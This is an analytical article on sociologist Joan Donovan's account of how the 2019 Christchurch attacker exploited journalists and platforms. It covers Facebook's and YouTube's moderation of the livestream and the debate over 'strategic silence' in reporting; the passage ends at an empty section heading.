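# Joan Donovan on the Christchurch attack: livestreamed violence, the press and the platforms

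## What happened online on 15 March 2019, and how did Donovan come to comment on it?

On 15 March 2019, a white supremacist shot and killed 51 people and wounded 40 others at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, during Friday prayers, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The attacker, an Australian, pleaded guilty a year later and was sentenced to life imprisonment without parole, the first such sentence in New Zealand's history. Copies of the video spread faster than platforms could remove them, and people immediately began arguing about who was to blame for its spread. Journalists called Joan Donovan, among others, a sociologist at Harvard University who studied how extremists win attention. She argued that the attacker had designed the attack to exploit journalists and technology companies, and that both were responsible for what they spread.

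Three terms recur in that argument. A platform is a service run by a company, such as Facebook, YouTube or Twitter, that hosts and distributes what its users post. Amplification is anything that widens a message's audience, such as a news story, a share, a search result or a recommendation. Content moderation is a platform's decisions, made by staff and software, about what to remove, limit or leave up.

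### From the announcement to the removal

The best timeline of the day comes from the Royal Commission of Inquiry that New Zealand's government set up after the attack. At 1.28 pm the attacker posted a message on 8chan, an anonymous and almost unmoderated message board that attracted white supremacists. The message directed readers to his Facebook page, which already had links to a 74-page document that most reports call his manifesto, a name Donovan objects to. The commission concluded that he wanted 8chan's users to spread his material, and that they did.

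The broadcast began at 1.33 pm, from a helmet camera linked to his phone. He opened fire at Masjid an-Nur (the Al Noor Mosque) at 1.40 pm, and the first emergency call reached police a minute later. The broadcast stopped at 1.51 pm, while he was driving to the Linwood Islamic Centre, so the killings there were not livestreamed. Facebook gives the broadcast's length as 17 minutes, but the commission's times, given in whole minutes, put it nearer 18. Police rammed his car and arrested him at about 2 pm.

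Nobody reported the video to Facebook while it was live. The first user report came 29 minutes after the stream started and 12 minutes after it ended (Rosen, 2019). By the commission's timeline, that was about 2.02 pm, around the time of the arrest. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, is the fullest account the company published.

Sources disagree about when Facebook acted. On the day of the attack, a company spokeswoman said that police had raised the alarm "shortly after the livestream commenced", according to The Hill's *Facebook, YouTube try to prevent spread of New Zealand shooting video*. Facebook did not cut off the broadcast, and the original video was still online when a user reported it 12 minutes after the stream ended. The German broadcaster DW later wrote that the attacker streamed for 17 minutes before Facebook removed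 the video, which reads as though the company had stopped the stream.

Four days after the attack, Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice-president for global policy, told Keall (2019), in *Facebook: Few people watched killer's livestream*, that the first alert came from New Zealand law enforcement "within an hour" and that the company then took the video down within minutes. Rosen's review and the company's earlier statement, Sonderby (2019), *Update on New Zealand*, also say the removal took minutes, but neither gives the time of the police call. These accounts put the removal somewhere between 2.02 pm and a little after 2.40 pm. Bromell (2021), in *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call*, says the video was online for "nearly an hour" before police flagged it, which is consistent with these accounts but more definite than anything Facebook said.

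Bickert's "first alert" seems inconsistent with the user report at 29 minutes. Rosen gives a likely explanation. Facebook prioritized reports about live videos, but once a broadcast had ended, it prioritized only reports of suicide. The first report on this video and several later ones gave other reasons, so Facebook did not prioritize them. Presumably nobody at the company had acted on them when the police got in touch.

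The footage misled the police too. According to Newshub's *Christchurch mosque attacks* (2023), officers told a coroner's inquest that headquarters had watched it on a delay, when the attacker was already in custody, and had mistaken it for live pictures of a new shooting at Masjid an-Nur. The attacker had also told the arresting officers that other gunmen were at large. An armed team therefore had to check the mosque for a second gunman before medics could reach the wounded, some of whom were lying among the dead.

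### What the figures count

All the Facebook numbers are the company's own. Five of them matter. The total of about 1.5 million comes from Sonderby's statement, and Rosen's review gives the other four:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | Views of the original video during the live broadcast |
| About 4,000 | All views of the original before Facebook removed it, live views included |
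| About 1.5 million | Copies that Facebook stopped or removed in the first 24 hours |
| More than 1.2 million | The part of that total that Facebook blocked at upload, before any user could watch |
| About 300,000 | The part that users managed to post and Facebook then removed |

News reports got some of these figures wrong. The headline of RNZ's *4000 people watched Facebook video before anyone reported it* (2019) refers to people, but Facebook counted views, and one person can watch twice. The headline also ends the count at the first report, while Facebook's figure includes views up to the video's removal. Bickert also spoke of people, but both of the company's written statements refer to views.

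Of the 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million were blocked and 300,000, or one in five, were not. Bickert said in an interview that 1.3 million were blocked, which would make the unblocked share closer to one in eight, but the two later written statements agree on 1.2 million.

The one-in-five figure covers only the copies that Facebook found. It leaves out any that went unnoticed that day, so the share that got through was at least a fifth.

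The number of copies also doesn't show how many people uploaded or watched the video. A single user could upload it many times, and a copy that stayed online for ten seconds counts the same as one that stayed up all day. RNZ noted at the time that Facebook did not say how often users watched the 300,000 copies. Views per copy could vary enormously. Bromell cites a researcher's screenshot of one copy on YouTube that had reached 773,009 views by 22 April, nearly 200 times the count for the original on Facebook. The count of copies also covers only 24 hours. By the end of September, Facebook had taken down 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, including images, audio and text as well as video.

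YouTube disclosed less. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said in an NPR interview carried by the Texas station KETR (2019) that at some points in the first few hours the company saw about one upload a second. Even if that peak rate had lasted a full day, it would have produced only 86,400 uploads. The "tens of thousands" of videos in the Washington Post account that The Independent reprinted therefore look about right, but the "hundreds of thousands" that Google engineers took down overnight, according to WBUR's *What Role Do Social Media Platforms Play In Radicalizing People*, look too high.

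YouTube's staff still could not keep up. They switched off several search functions and stopped sending flagged videos to human reviewers, so that videos picked out by the software came down faster. Skipping human review leads to mistakes. *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (The Atlantic, 2019) cites Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform liability at Stanford, who said that a company that takes people out of the decision has to accept the loss of some "legal and important speech".

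### Why the software missed it

Facebook was relying on two kinds of software, and they failed for different reasons.

The first kind looks at footage that nobody has seen before and estimates whether it shows something forbidden. Engineers train such a system on many thousands of examples until it can recognize patterns common to nudity or graphic violence. Rosen says the system missed the video because Facebook had very few examples of attacks filmed like this one, which are rare, and because the footage resembled video game streams, which are common and harmless. A more sensitive system would have flagged thousands of game streams, and reviewers might have missed the real emergency among them. Bromell also mentions that Facebook's counter-terrorism policy director reportedly told members of the US Congress that the video contained "not enough gore" for the software to react.

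Rosen's account is plausible, though it is a company's explanation of its own failure. How hard the trade-off was depends on the rate of false alarms. Rosen speaks of millions of live broadcasts a day. If there were two million, for example, a system that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would raise 20,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers would have to check each within minutes for the system to be useful. If it wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, there would be 200 a day, which a company with about 15,000 content reviewers could surely manage. Rosen gives no rate, so outsiders cannot tell which case was closer to the truth.

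The second kind of software is hash matching, which recognises copies of a known file. A program reduces a video to a set of numbers, called a hash, and stores it. When a user uploads a file, the program computes its hash and checks it against the stored list. Nobody can easily turn a hash back into the video, so companies can share hashes without sharing the footage. Several already did this through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017.

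Matching could not detect the live broadcast because there was no known file to compare it with. As Sonderby describes, it could start only after Facebook had found, removed and hashed the original. By then at least one viewer had saved a copy, and a user on 8chan had posted a link to one. Rosen believes the wider circulation began there.

The altered copies were a separate problem. Facebook's software looked for videos "visually similar" to the original, but any such system needs a cut-off, and a copy that differs by more than the cut-off allows is treated as a new video and let through. A looser cut-off catches more copies but also starts to catch innocent footage. Facebook had to find each version that fell outside the limit before the software could block it, and it found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It shared them with the other companies through the forum's database and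 began comparing soundtracks too.

Rosen describes a core group who kept uploading edited versions to defeat detection, and a much larger number of people who made matching harder without meaning to. Facebook had done better against Islamic State propaganda, but Rosen points out that those videos went to a committed following. Mainstream news organisations did not rebroadcast them, and ordinary users did not share them in large numbers. News organisations did show parts of the Christchurch video, which is one reason the argument about platforms soon became an argument about the press too.

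### Donovan in March 2019

Donovan had been working on both halves of that argument for some time. In March 2019 she was at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the press and politics, and ran its Technology and Social Change Research Project. Before that she had led research on media manipulation at Data & Society, an independent research institute, and some reports after the attack still gave both affiliations. In 2018 she and the institute's founder, danah boyd, had argued for "strategic silence", the idea that editors should sometimes withhold coverage that would do harm.

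Donovan told the interviewer in PBS's *The role of media and technology after terror attacks* that her research centred on how the press had dealt with white supremacists since the 1920s. She had earlier studied white supremacists' use of genetic ancestry tests. She also belonged to the International Hate Observatory, a project at the MIT Media Lab, according to an author's note to an article she wrote with Baumgartner, Bermejo and colleagues. Reporters who rang her that week were therefore asking about things she had already studied, though she had no special access to the investigation or to Facebook's data. She has been an assistant professor at Boston University since 2023.

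Her main public statements on the attack and its coverage in 2019 were these:

- March, Twitter and *Mother Jones*: posts advising people on how to treat the attacker's material, with a further comment to the magazine, in Mother Jones' *How the Suspected New Zealand Gunman Weaponized the Internet* (2019).
- March, *The Atlantic*: her own essay, Donovan (2019), *How Hate Groups’ Secret Sound System Works*.
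- 20 March, *Columbia Journalism Review*: remarks to Emily Bell, director of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in CJR's *Terrorism bred online requires anticipatory, not reactionary coverage* (2019).
- 20 March, the Boston radio station WBUR: an interview about the platforms' responsibilities.
- Soon after the attack, broadcast interviews with PBS and with Bob Garfield of WNYC Studios.
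- 4 August, PBS NewsHour: advice to news organisations on covering white supremacist shootings.

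## How, on Donovan's account, did the attacker exploit journalists and platforms?

Donovan never set out the whole argument in one place, but her posts, interviews and essay from March 2019 describe a four-part plan. The attacker prepared his online accounts for reporters to find, and he wrote a document that worked as a press kit. He filled the document with names and phrases that would lead curious readers to far-right material. He also counted on strangers to copy the video once platforms began deleting it. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

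### Accounts and a document made for reporters

On the day of the attack, Donovan wrote on Twitter that most of the attacker's social media was new, and called it "an attempt to get journalists to see a unified narrative". After a mass killing, reporters search for the suspect's name and comb any accounts they find for a motive. An attacker who fills his accounts that same week can choose what reporters see, without the jokes, quarrels and changes of mind that ten years of posts would contain.

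Donovan's theory predicts that the attacker would use new accounts, and the dates broadly fit. He had opened his Twitter account only in February, according to Mother Jones, and he seems to have posted nothing recent on Facebook until the Wednesday before the attack, when he shared a batch of links about his white nationalist views. But he may have used new accounts and posted little simply to keep his plans secret. The Royal Commission of Inquiry found that he was cautious and generally tried not to attract attention.

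Later research favours Donovan's account. Wilson, Renner and colleagues (2024), in *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out*, reported that the attacker had posted anonymously on another message board, 4chan, for four years. Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski have since attributed about 400 posts to him by matching grammar, word choice and odd capitalisation. In the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026), an article on their book, Wilson describes the posts as candid and the manifesto as "propaganda and lies". Identifying an anonymous poster by style is less certain than using account records. If the match is right, he left a long public record, and reporters in March 2019 saw only the part he had prepared.

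Donovan told Mother Jones that the attacker "tried to meme himself into existence by producing a press kit", the packet of background, pictures and quotations that a company or campaign gives reporters to use in their stories. Speaking to Bob Garfield on WNYC's On the Media, she objected to the word "manifesto" because it lends such writing the dignity of artists and great thinkers. She preferred "rant" or "screed" because the ideas were disjointed. A disjointed document can still work as a press kit, since a reporter on deadline needs only a usable line from it, and part of this one is an interview that the attacker conducted with himself.

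The attacker's attempt to exploit journalists and platforms is clearer from how he distributed the document than from how he wrote it. At 1.26 pm he posted links on Facebook to copies on seven file-sharing sites, so no single company could remove them all. He posted on 8chan two minutes later. At 1.32 pm, eight minutes before the first shots, he emailed the document. The Royal Commission of Inquiry counted 34 recipients, including the prime minister's office, the leader of the opposition and the Parliamentary Service, so fewer than 34 were newsrooms. Early accounts had said that the email went to about 70 media outlets.

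The attacker's covering note described the attack in the past tense, although it had not yet begun. He was evidently writing for people who would open the email afterwards and want an explanation. Press offices work the same way, and the note is the best evidence for Donovan's comparison. However, politicians got the same email, and 8chan's users got the links before any journalist did.

### Keywords as bait

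Donovan also warned that day that the document was "bait", "loaded with keywords that lead down far-right rabbit holes". Her co-author danah boyd had explained the mechanism to an audience of journalists six months earlier, in *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism* (boyd, 2018). She said manipulators first create a spectacle on social media that news organisations will cover. They frame it with a phrase of their own, so that people who see the phrase in the news search for it online. Then they provoke platforms into banning them and pose as martyrs. The first two steps fit Christchurch well, but the last has little bearing on it.

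The framing step relies on what Michael Golebiewski, of Microsoft's search engine Bing, called a data void, a search term with few ordinary results. A propagandist's page that uses the term appears near the top of the results because few newspapers or universities have published pages that would outrank it.

One example is "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", a name used by men who blame women for their loneliness. In 2018 a man drove a van into people on the streets of Toronto, and a Facebook post then surfaced that seemed to link him, through that word, to an earlier killer in California. Most of the public had never heard the word, but reporters repeated it, and readers searched for it and found the forums where such men encouraged one another. Reporters could have described the misogyny, boyd argued, without giving readers the search term. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Data & Society,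 drew the same comparison on the day of the Christchurch attack.

Denying a phrase also spreads it. Conspiracy theorists call the survivors of shootings "crisis actors", and boyd reports that searches for the term spiked once news organisations started rejecting it. People who distrust the press were the most likely to look it up.

Donovan's word "bait" covers two kinds of material in the Christchurch attack, only one of which depends on data voids. Searching for a slogan or in-joke from a message board may well lead into a data void. But the attacker also used famous names, and searches for those returned plenty of ordinary results. During the broadcast he told viewers to subscribe to PewDiePie, a hugely popular YouTuber, and his document mentioned the video games Fortnite and Spyro and praised a conservative media figure. These references gave reporters something familiar for a headline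 and left people arguing about what he had meant seriously. The Royal Commission of Inquiry concluded that several sections of the document were "just trolling exercises".

The writing on the attacker's guns and magazines had a narrower audience. It included more than 200 references to people, events and ideas, in shorthand that the Royal Commission of Inquiry says he meant like-minded people to recognise. He seems to have written it more to greet those people than to attract newcomers.

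Donovan and boyd don't count how many readers searched for such phrases, what they found or how many of them stayed. The spike in searches for "crisis actor" supports the claim that news stories lead readers to search, but the claim that searching then converts them rests only on plausible examples.

### Copies made by other people

In her *Atlantic* essay, Donovan wrote that social media had "fundamentally changed who controls the volume on certain social issues". Platform companies wanted to believe that they connected people without gatekeepers. She argued that the same connections let extremists find one another, organise and harass people into silence. According to a passage quoted in The Week's *6 perspectives on social media's hate problem*, the attacker "knew that others would be recording and archiving" his video so that they could upload it again after platforms took it down.

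Donovan was plainly right about the effect. Hardly anyone watched live, and nearly all of the video's reach came from other people's copies. "Knew" is a strong word for what the attacker was thinking, but his appeal to 8chan's users shows that he at least hoped for help.

The attacker is unlikely to have foreseen everyone who helped spread his video. Donovan told Garfield that many uploaders were not supporters and that some wanted clicks and money, though she gave no evidence of how many. Some who reused the footage were openly hostile to him. Bromell records that at least eight campaign rallies for Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, featured a blurred version, despite protests from New Zealand and Australia. The video still appears in criminal cases. The Jewish Chronicle's *Teen accused of stirring up Jew-hate* (2026) reports that British prosecutors have accused an 18-year-old of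 sharing it.

All claims here about the attacker's intent are inferences, and planning for publicity doesn't mean he was insincere. The commission found private planning documents from as early as February 2018, which he later deleted and never meant anyone to see. The 4chan posts, if they are his, show years of the same hatred where he wasn't writing for the press. He seems to have believed most of the ideology and also packaged it for publicity. Donovan's comparison of the document to a press kit helps editors decide how to handle it, but doesn't establish which parts he meant sincerely.

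### Poway and El Paso

On 27 April 2019, six weeks after Christchurch, a 19-year-old attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, killing a woman and wounding three other people. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online extremism, traces his preparations in *Christchurch-Style Terrorism Reaches American Shores*. About two hours before the attack, he uploaded a document to two hosting services. He then announced his plans on 8chan under the same title the Christchurch attacker had used. His post linked to the document and a Facebook stream, and listed songs he planned to play.

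The stream never appeared. Frustrated 8chan users said he had forgotten to make it public, which would mean Facebook didn't stop it. Twitter blocked links to the document, and DFRLab found that the people who tried hardest to get around the block were curious or outraged onlookers rather than white nationalists.

On 3 August a gunman killed 22 people at a shopping centre in El Paso, Texas, that he expected to be full of Mexicans, as SPLC's *Hate is Alive in America* (2019) reported two days later. A 23rd victim died the following year. Bellingcat's *The El Paso Shooting and the Gamification of Terror* (2019) reports that he posted on 8chan at 10.15 am local time, just before the first reports of shooting, and attached a four-page document. He did not broadcast the attack, so the message board and the document were common to all three attacks, but video was not.

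Donovan described the pattern that month in an NBC News essay, *El Paso shooter wasn't a 'lone wolf'* (2019). A person planning an attack posts on a fringe message board and then carries it out. News organisations pick up and amplify the post. Reporters then interview police and experts on extremism, who put the attacker's ideas in context and so validate them. Donovan, who is such an expert herself, said that experts also needed to take more care.

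The Poway attack does not fit well with the part of Donovan's account that concerns the press. The attacker said he had been reading 8chan for a year and a half, so he could have found the Christchurch document, the video and the hero worship there without any news coverage. Donovan's main worry, that coverage brings new people to such boards, may well be right, but he was already there. News reports probably did matter on the board in another way. After Christchurch, its users kept a "score" of the dead and followed the condition of the wounded in hospital, presumably relying on the news for much of this information.

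### Were they "lone wolves"?

In the American debate Donovan was addressing, a "lone wolf" is an isolated person who acts on extreme beliefs without orders from any organisation. After three such attacks in five months, she thought it was time to re-evaluate the idea. She wrote that these men were "never alone online". Their writings increasingly referred to one another, and the message boards amounted to a "hive" of people ready to offer advice and support.

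The Royal Commission of Inquiry kept the label "lone actor" for the Christchurch attacker. It found no evidence that anyone else had helped him, had known of his plans or had given him "personalised encouragement", though it thought far-right communities online had probably affected his thinking. Much of the disagreement is over words, because the commission was asking who took part in the attack while Donovan was asking whom he associated with. Bromell accepts both answers and calls him a lone actor but not a lone wolf. A scholar of political violence writing in The Conversation sides with Donovan and says extremists are "almost always part of a pack".

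Part of the dispute is factual. The commission found no sign that anyone else advised or supported the Christchurch attacker. The 4chan posts have since weakened its finding that nobody knew of his plans. Wilson says that the attacker wrote there twice, while living in New Zealand, that he would attack mosques in the South Island. Anyone reading could have seen the posts, but that doesn't mean anyone believed him, let alone helped him.

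Wilson also faults the Royal Commission of Inquiry for accepting the attacker's claim that he didn't use extreme right-wing websites. That criticism is a little unfair, because the commission recorded that he admitted visiting 4chan and 8chan. It also thought he had likely posted there, though it had no direct evidence of this.

### What is known about imitation

The Poway attacker credited Christchurch in his document and said he had begun planning about six weeks earlier, which would be almost the day after that attack. But if these documents are press kits, attackers' claims in them about their inspiration also deserve suspicion, and DFRLab caught him passing off a line from a video game as a Bible verse. His choice of the same board, post title and kind of broadcast is better evidence of Christchurch's influence.

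Bromell lists further attacks or plots in Germany, Norway and Singapore that the Christchurch material inspired. Wilson went further in 2026, calling the attacker "the most influential far-right terrorist ever". That judgement is defensible, but it leaves open how many of these people would have attacked someone anyway, copying a different model.

By September 2026 prosecutors in California had charged a 17-year-old girl with murder over a shooting at a San Diego mosque in which three people died. Miller (2026), in *Teen who livestreamed California mosque shooting charged with murder*, reports that she is accused of livestreaming the attack and circulating the attackers' writings. If the prosecutors are right, the San Diego attackers had an accomplice to spread their material, whereas the Christchurch attacker had to rely on strangers. The charge alone doesn't establish where the San Diego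 attackers got the idea.

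## What did Donovan ask of journalists, and was it good advice?

Donovan asked journalists to report the attack without passing on the attacker's message. Most of her advice was sound, particularly on links, footage and interviews with white supremacists, because readers lose very little when journalists follow it. Her first instruction about the manifesto, not to explain it at all, was harder to defend, and she had loosened it by August 2019.

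### What strategic silence covers

Donovan called the policy strategic silence. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Strategic silence*, an entry in her own project's reference work, defines it as "the use of editorial discretion for the public good" and gives newsroom standards on suicide as an example. That definition could cover almost any decision to hold something back, but after a mass killing Donovan meant specifically that editors should report the killing and withhold the attacker's message, links to it and his own voice. She told PBS News Hour in August 2019 that journalists must cover shootings because people nearby need to know whether other attackers are at large and whether to stay at home.

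She was not always so careful. The Journalist's Resource's *10 tips for covering white supremacy and far-right extremists*, based on interviews with Donovan and another sociologist that July, describes strategic silence as "avoiding covering white supremacist events and ideas". An editor can ignore a rally of thirty people but not the Christchurch attack. The wider wording probably helps explain why so many journalists thought she wanted them to say nothing.

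### The Klan and suicide

Donovan and boyd based their argument in *Stop the Presses?* (2019) on how the American press had covered suicide and white violence in the past.

A well-known warning about covering extremists dates from 1921, when the New York World printed a picture of a Ku Klux Klan membership form in an exposé. Thousands of readers tore it out and joined, according to a historian cited in Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you'll know who I am*. Black newspapers of the 1920s practised what they called "dignified silence" about the Klan, and Jewish organisations later urged editors to "quarantine" American Nazis. Donovan and boyd say that in the 1960s the American Nazi Party recruited more members where local papers covered it than where Jewish groups had persuaded papers not to. This suggests that coverage helped recruitment, but towns with well-organised Jewish groups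 may have been poor recruiting grounds anyway.

Some reporters in the 1970s took a middle course in covering the Klan. Whitney Phillips, a media scholar who interviewed them, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Should we cover right-wing extremism?* (2018) that one North Carolina newsroom reported only the basic facts of Klan rallies and asked nobody there for quotes. Donovan wanted something close to this after Christchurch.

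Other parts of the history support her advice less well. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Media can help fight misinformation, says Harvard's Joan Donovan* (2019), Donovan said her research found that the Klan had courted reporters for favourable coverage. As the press warmed to the civil rights movement, Klan violence increased, along with torch marches and cross burnings. A group that loses easy publicity may stage something worse to get it back. In Idaho, the Sandpoint Daily Bee gave up its earlier policy on covering the Aryan Nations, a neo-Nazi group. From this, Crooks and Liars' *It Isn't Just The New York Times That Has Normalized Nazis* (2017) concluded that extremists "always interpret silence as tacit approval".

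The suicide precedent has better research behind it. Studies of copycat suicides, known as the Werther effect, show that the way a news outlet covers a suicide can affect how likely others are to copy it, as boyd told journalists in 2018. Donovan and others argued that publicising a killer's motives carries a similar risk. Mathew Ingram, in Columbia Journalism Review (2019), doubted that the two were so alike. Readers can understand a suicide without learning the method, but to understand Christchurch they need to know that the attacker hated Muslims. The analogy therefore works well for his footage and staging, but less well for his ideas.

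### From "don't decode" to "read and paraphrase"

On the day of the attack, Donovan posted advice for reporters: "Don't share or decode the manifesto." Decoding it would mean explaining its references and in-jokes. She wanted them to put pressure on Facebook instead, and added, "The platform is the story." She told On the Media that a link takes readers away from the journalist's explanation and into forums that treat the attacker as a hero. She also said that dwelling on his words would crowd out the conversation the public needed about Islamophobia.

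After El Paso, her advice was less restrictive. She told PBS that journalists should read attackers' manifestos, put any part they use in context, and paraphrase where they can. They should also consult racial justice groups and report the long-term harm to victims and their communities. She said a reporter who ends up chasing strange keywords has probably not found the lead, though the material might make a longer article weeks later. The Shorenstein Center reported that month that she also wanted pictures and biographies of the people attacked.

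Paraphrasing helps reporters avoid printing code words that extremists put into their remarks and that the reporters don't recognise. Donovan's example was a New York Times profile whose subject used "Hail Victory", a nod to other neo-Nazis. But a reporter has to decode a phrase to paraphrase it properly. The August advice is better than the March advice because it requires some of the work that the March advice ruled out.

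Donovan thought the press had done better after Christchurch than after earlier attacks. "I facetiously have been declaring that we're winning," she told On the Media. Since 2016 she had been asking reporters to stop calling white supremacists for comment, and this time she had not seen any do so. Few had linked to the manifesto, although some printed screenshots.

The exceptions were serious. The Mirror in Britain ran edited footage and later apologised, and the Daily Mail's site had a clip that played automatically. England (2019), in *British Tabloids Amplified Terrorist Propaganda Following Christchurch Attack, Analysis Finds*, reports that a campaign group's analysis named both papers and the Sun. Sky News Australia also broadcast footage, and a New Zealand broadcaster stopped carrying the channel, according to Hermansson (2019), in *Terror doesn’t end when the last bullet has been fired*.

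### Would a Muslim attacker's text have been treated the same way?

The day after the attack, the PBS presenter Hari Sreenivasan asked Donovan whether there was a double standard in how people treated the attacker's document. Critics had told him that if a Muslim had left such a document, the FBI and everyone else would have gone through every paragraph and blamed whatever had inspired it.

Donovan replied, "I don't think so," and said that many people were already trying to hold the Trump administration to account for language like the attacker's. She agreed that the American government was paying too little attention to white nationalists. She also told PBS News Hour that she meant strategic silence for white supremacist ideology in particular, not for everything bad online.

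Her answer only partly addresses the criticism. Comparing a politician's language with an attacker's requires reporting some of what the attacker wrote, as Donovan herself did in that interview. Limiting the policy to white supremacists could also lead people to suspect that they are treated more gently than others.

The evidence is mixed on whether the press treats white and Islamist attackers alike. Mainstream outlets rarely publish Islamic State videos, as Hermansson notes, so in that respect they treated the Christchurch footage less strictly. *Can White Shooters Be Terrorists?* found that the words "terrorist" and "terrorism" appeared more often in Christchurch coverage than in stories about earlier white attackers with ideological motives. New Zealand's own press had a poor record, though. Pacific Media Watch cites a 2018 paper on 14,349 New Zealand stories that featured Islam, which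 found that 90 per cent also mentioned jihad or Islamic terrorism. A consistent newsroom would withhold the propaganda of both kinds of attacker and investigate what influenced them.

### What the coverage study counted

Donovan helped to measure how far the press had followed advice like hers. She worked with Jason Baumgartner, Fernando Bermejo, Emily Ndulue and Ethan Zuckerman on 6,337 stories from 508 national English-language sources in New Zealand, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Their results appeared in Columbia Journalism Review's *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting*. They took seven guidelines from No Notoriety, a campaign that the parents of a man killed in a 2012 cinema shooting had founded, and from similar groups:

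- Leave out the attacker's name.
- Don't name or link to the forum where he promoted the attack.
- Don't name or link to his manifesto.
- Don't describe his ideology.
- Don't name or publish memes connected with it.
- Don't call him a troll or his actions trolling.
- Put "alt-right" in quotation marks or qualify it with a phrase such as "so-called".

A week after the attack, none of the sources linked directly to the manifesto or the forum, though the Daily Mail had let readers download the manifesto until critics objected. None had interviewed prominent white supremacists about the attacker's ideology. The study supports Donovan's impression on both points.

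Naming the attacker was the most common breach. According to the article, 14 per cent of American publications and 30 per cent of British ones did so, though a later remark suggests that these may be shares of stories rather than of publications. The Daily Mail and the Guardian's US edition broke all seven guidelines, the BBC six and the New Zealand Herald four. The team seems to have counted a guideline as broken if any story broke it, which puts outlets that published a lot at a disadvantage.

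Readers saw the name more often than those rates imply. Fewer than a fifth of all stories included it, but 47 per cent of those shared more than 50,000 times on Facebook did. The name was not necessarily why people shared them, since outlets with huge audiences, such as the BBC and the Mail, used it. The week's most popular story was the Herald's set of biographies of the victims, with almost 1.4 million shares. The BBC's most popular story, which named both the attacker and his manifesto, had almost 700,000.

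An experiment described in Nieman Reports also suggests that editors can hold an audience without focusing on the killer. When researchers offered people stories about a school shooting, 73 per cent read past the first paragraph if the story was about someone who had stopped the attack, compared with 56 per cent if it was about the killer and 52 per cent if it was about a victim.

The study gives less support to Donovan's claim that attention to the attacker's ideas displaces discussion of Islamophobia. Canadian outlets used that word or a closely related one in 22 per cent of stories, twice the rate of the next country, the United States. Yet they also mentioned specific phrases from the manifesto in 11.7 per cent of stories, about as often as American outlets discussed its ideas. New Zealand's outlets mostly kept to the guidelines but used the word in only 5 per cent of stories. They also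 ran many stories about public support for Muslims, which a count of one word would miss.

Donovan was judging the press by rules that closely resembled her own advice. Her involvement probably did little to distort the counts, because it's fairly easy to check whether a story contains a name. The bigger problem is that the team assumed the rules were good. They praised a New York Times analysis by Kevin Roose as thoughtful, although it named the attacker and the forum and included phrases that lead to conspiracy theories. The study also covers only one attack, so it can't confirm that coverage had improved.

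### The objections

Robert Evans, who wrote Bellingcat's report on the attacker's online references, told Bell in CJR that the manifesto was "not dangerous to the average reader". He said the people it would influence most were already in the internet's dark corners. Evans would not have published it in full, but he thought it was important to explain what had radicalised the attacker. He also argued that thin coverage of far-right terrorists had let platforms ignore their content, whereas political pressure had driven Islamic State off most of the open web.

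Donovan would reply to the first point that coverage sends new people looking. After the Toronto van attack, searches for "incel" rose 20-fold in a day and stayed higher than before, according to Nieman Reports. She and Evans mostly agree on the second point, since she too wanted reporters to pursue the platforms, but they differ over how much detail that takes. Phillips, in Pacific Standard's *Does the Media Need to Report on Extremist Manifestos?*, doubted that the average American needed to know about 8chan, and suggested stories about failures of moderation and the money that platforms make from hate. But Evans wanted people to take 8chan itself seriously as a source of terrorism, and a newspaper can hardly argue for that without naming the site.

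Chris Anderson, a professor at the University of Leeds, called it "misguided" to take a blanket view on reporting these ideas. Donovan's post on the day of the attack did read like a blanket rule. Hermansson, writing for the anti-racist group HOPE not hate, argued that if journalists don't explain an attacker's terms, someone less competent or the far right will.

Donovan and boyd's own account of data voids supports this objection, because boyd acknowledged that Google and Bing rely on news stories to fill voids on breaking topics. Explaining an obscure phrase may spread it, but once many people are searching for it, they are better off finding a careful article than a propagandist's page. Jane Lytvynenko of BuzzFeed followed roughly this rule. She said in First Draft's *A time of great shift* (2019) that her newsroom held back much of what it saw to avoid being the outlet that brought it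 into the mainstream.

The people under attack may also want to know more. At the El Paso Times, one Hispanic editor thought his community would want to know exactly what the gunman had written about them. His colleague Lauren Villagran worried about giving the gunman a platform and causing more trauma, and she quoted him sparingly. Phillips has argued that people under threat from white supremacists see such coverage as handing out weapons against them. Both reactions are reasonable, and an editor can't assume that every victim's community wants the press to leave out the attacker's words.

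Bell's own objection was political. She searched government-friendly outlets in Russia, Hungary and the Philippines, and found that most either left out the attacker and his motives or were vague about them. In the United States, the right-wing host Ben Shapiro urged followers to ignore the killer's identity and ideals. Bell reported the suspicion that such silence suits commentators who have published anti-Muslim material themselves and would rather not discuss how it resembles the killer's ideals.

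Bell's search was quick, and those outlets may be vague about most foreign crimes. Donovan could also answer that she wanted more reporting on white supremacy and Islamophobia, the opposite of what Bell found. Still, an outlet that never mentioned the motive would have got a perfect score on the coverage study's rule against describing ideology. A newsroom that follows that rule without also reporting on hostility to Muslims does what Bell feared.

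### Strategic amplification

By September 2018 boyd was unhappy with the word "silence". Journalists were outraged by it however much she and Donovan stressed "strategic", and one newspaper publisher compared the idea to the Pentagon telling him what not to print. boyd answered that editors choose what to amplify every day, and asked them to think as hard about the risk of helping manipulators as they do about the risk of upsetting governments.

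*Stop the Presses?* turned this into a proposal called strategic amplification. News organisations and platform companies would develop standards for what they spread, and be accountable for the news they produce and the algorithms that distribute it. This deals with much of Anderson's objection, because an editor can publish an explanation when it serves the public. It also answers Bell better, because the editor has to decide what to promote as well as what to leave out. Evans gets the pressure on platforms he wanted, but not necessarily the detail he wanted.

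Donovan's advice doesn't settle who decides what serves the public, a question the filmmaker Errol Morris raised in Nieman Reports. That question has become harder to answer as extremist ideas have moved into ordinary politics. PEN America's *Hate in the Headlines* (2022) cites a poll in which one in three American adults believed that a group was trying to replace native-born Americans with immigrants for electoral gain. A newspaper can choose not to print a killer's version of that idea, but voters need to know when a candidate holds it.

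### Does coverage cause imitation?

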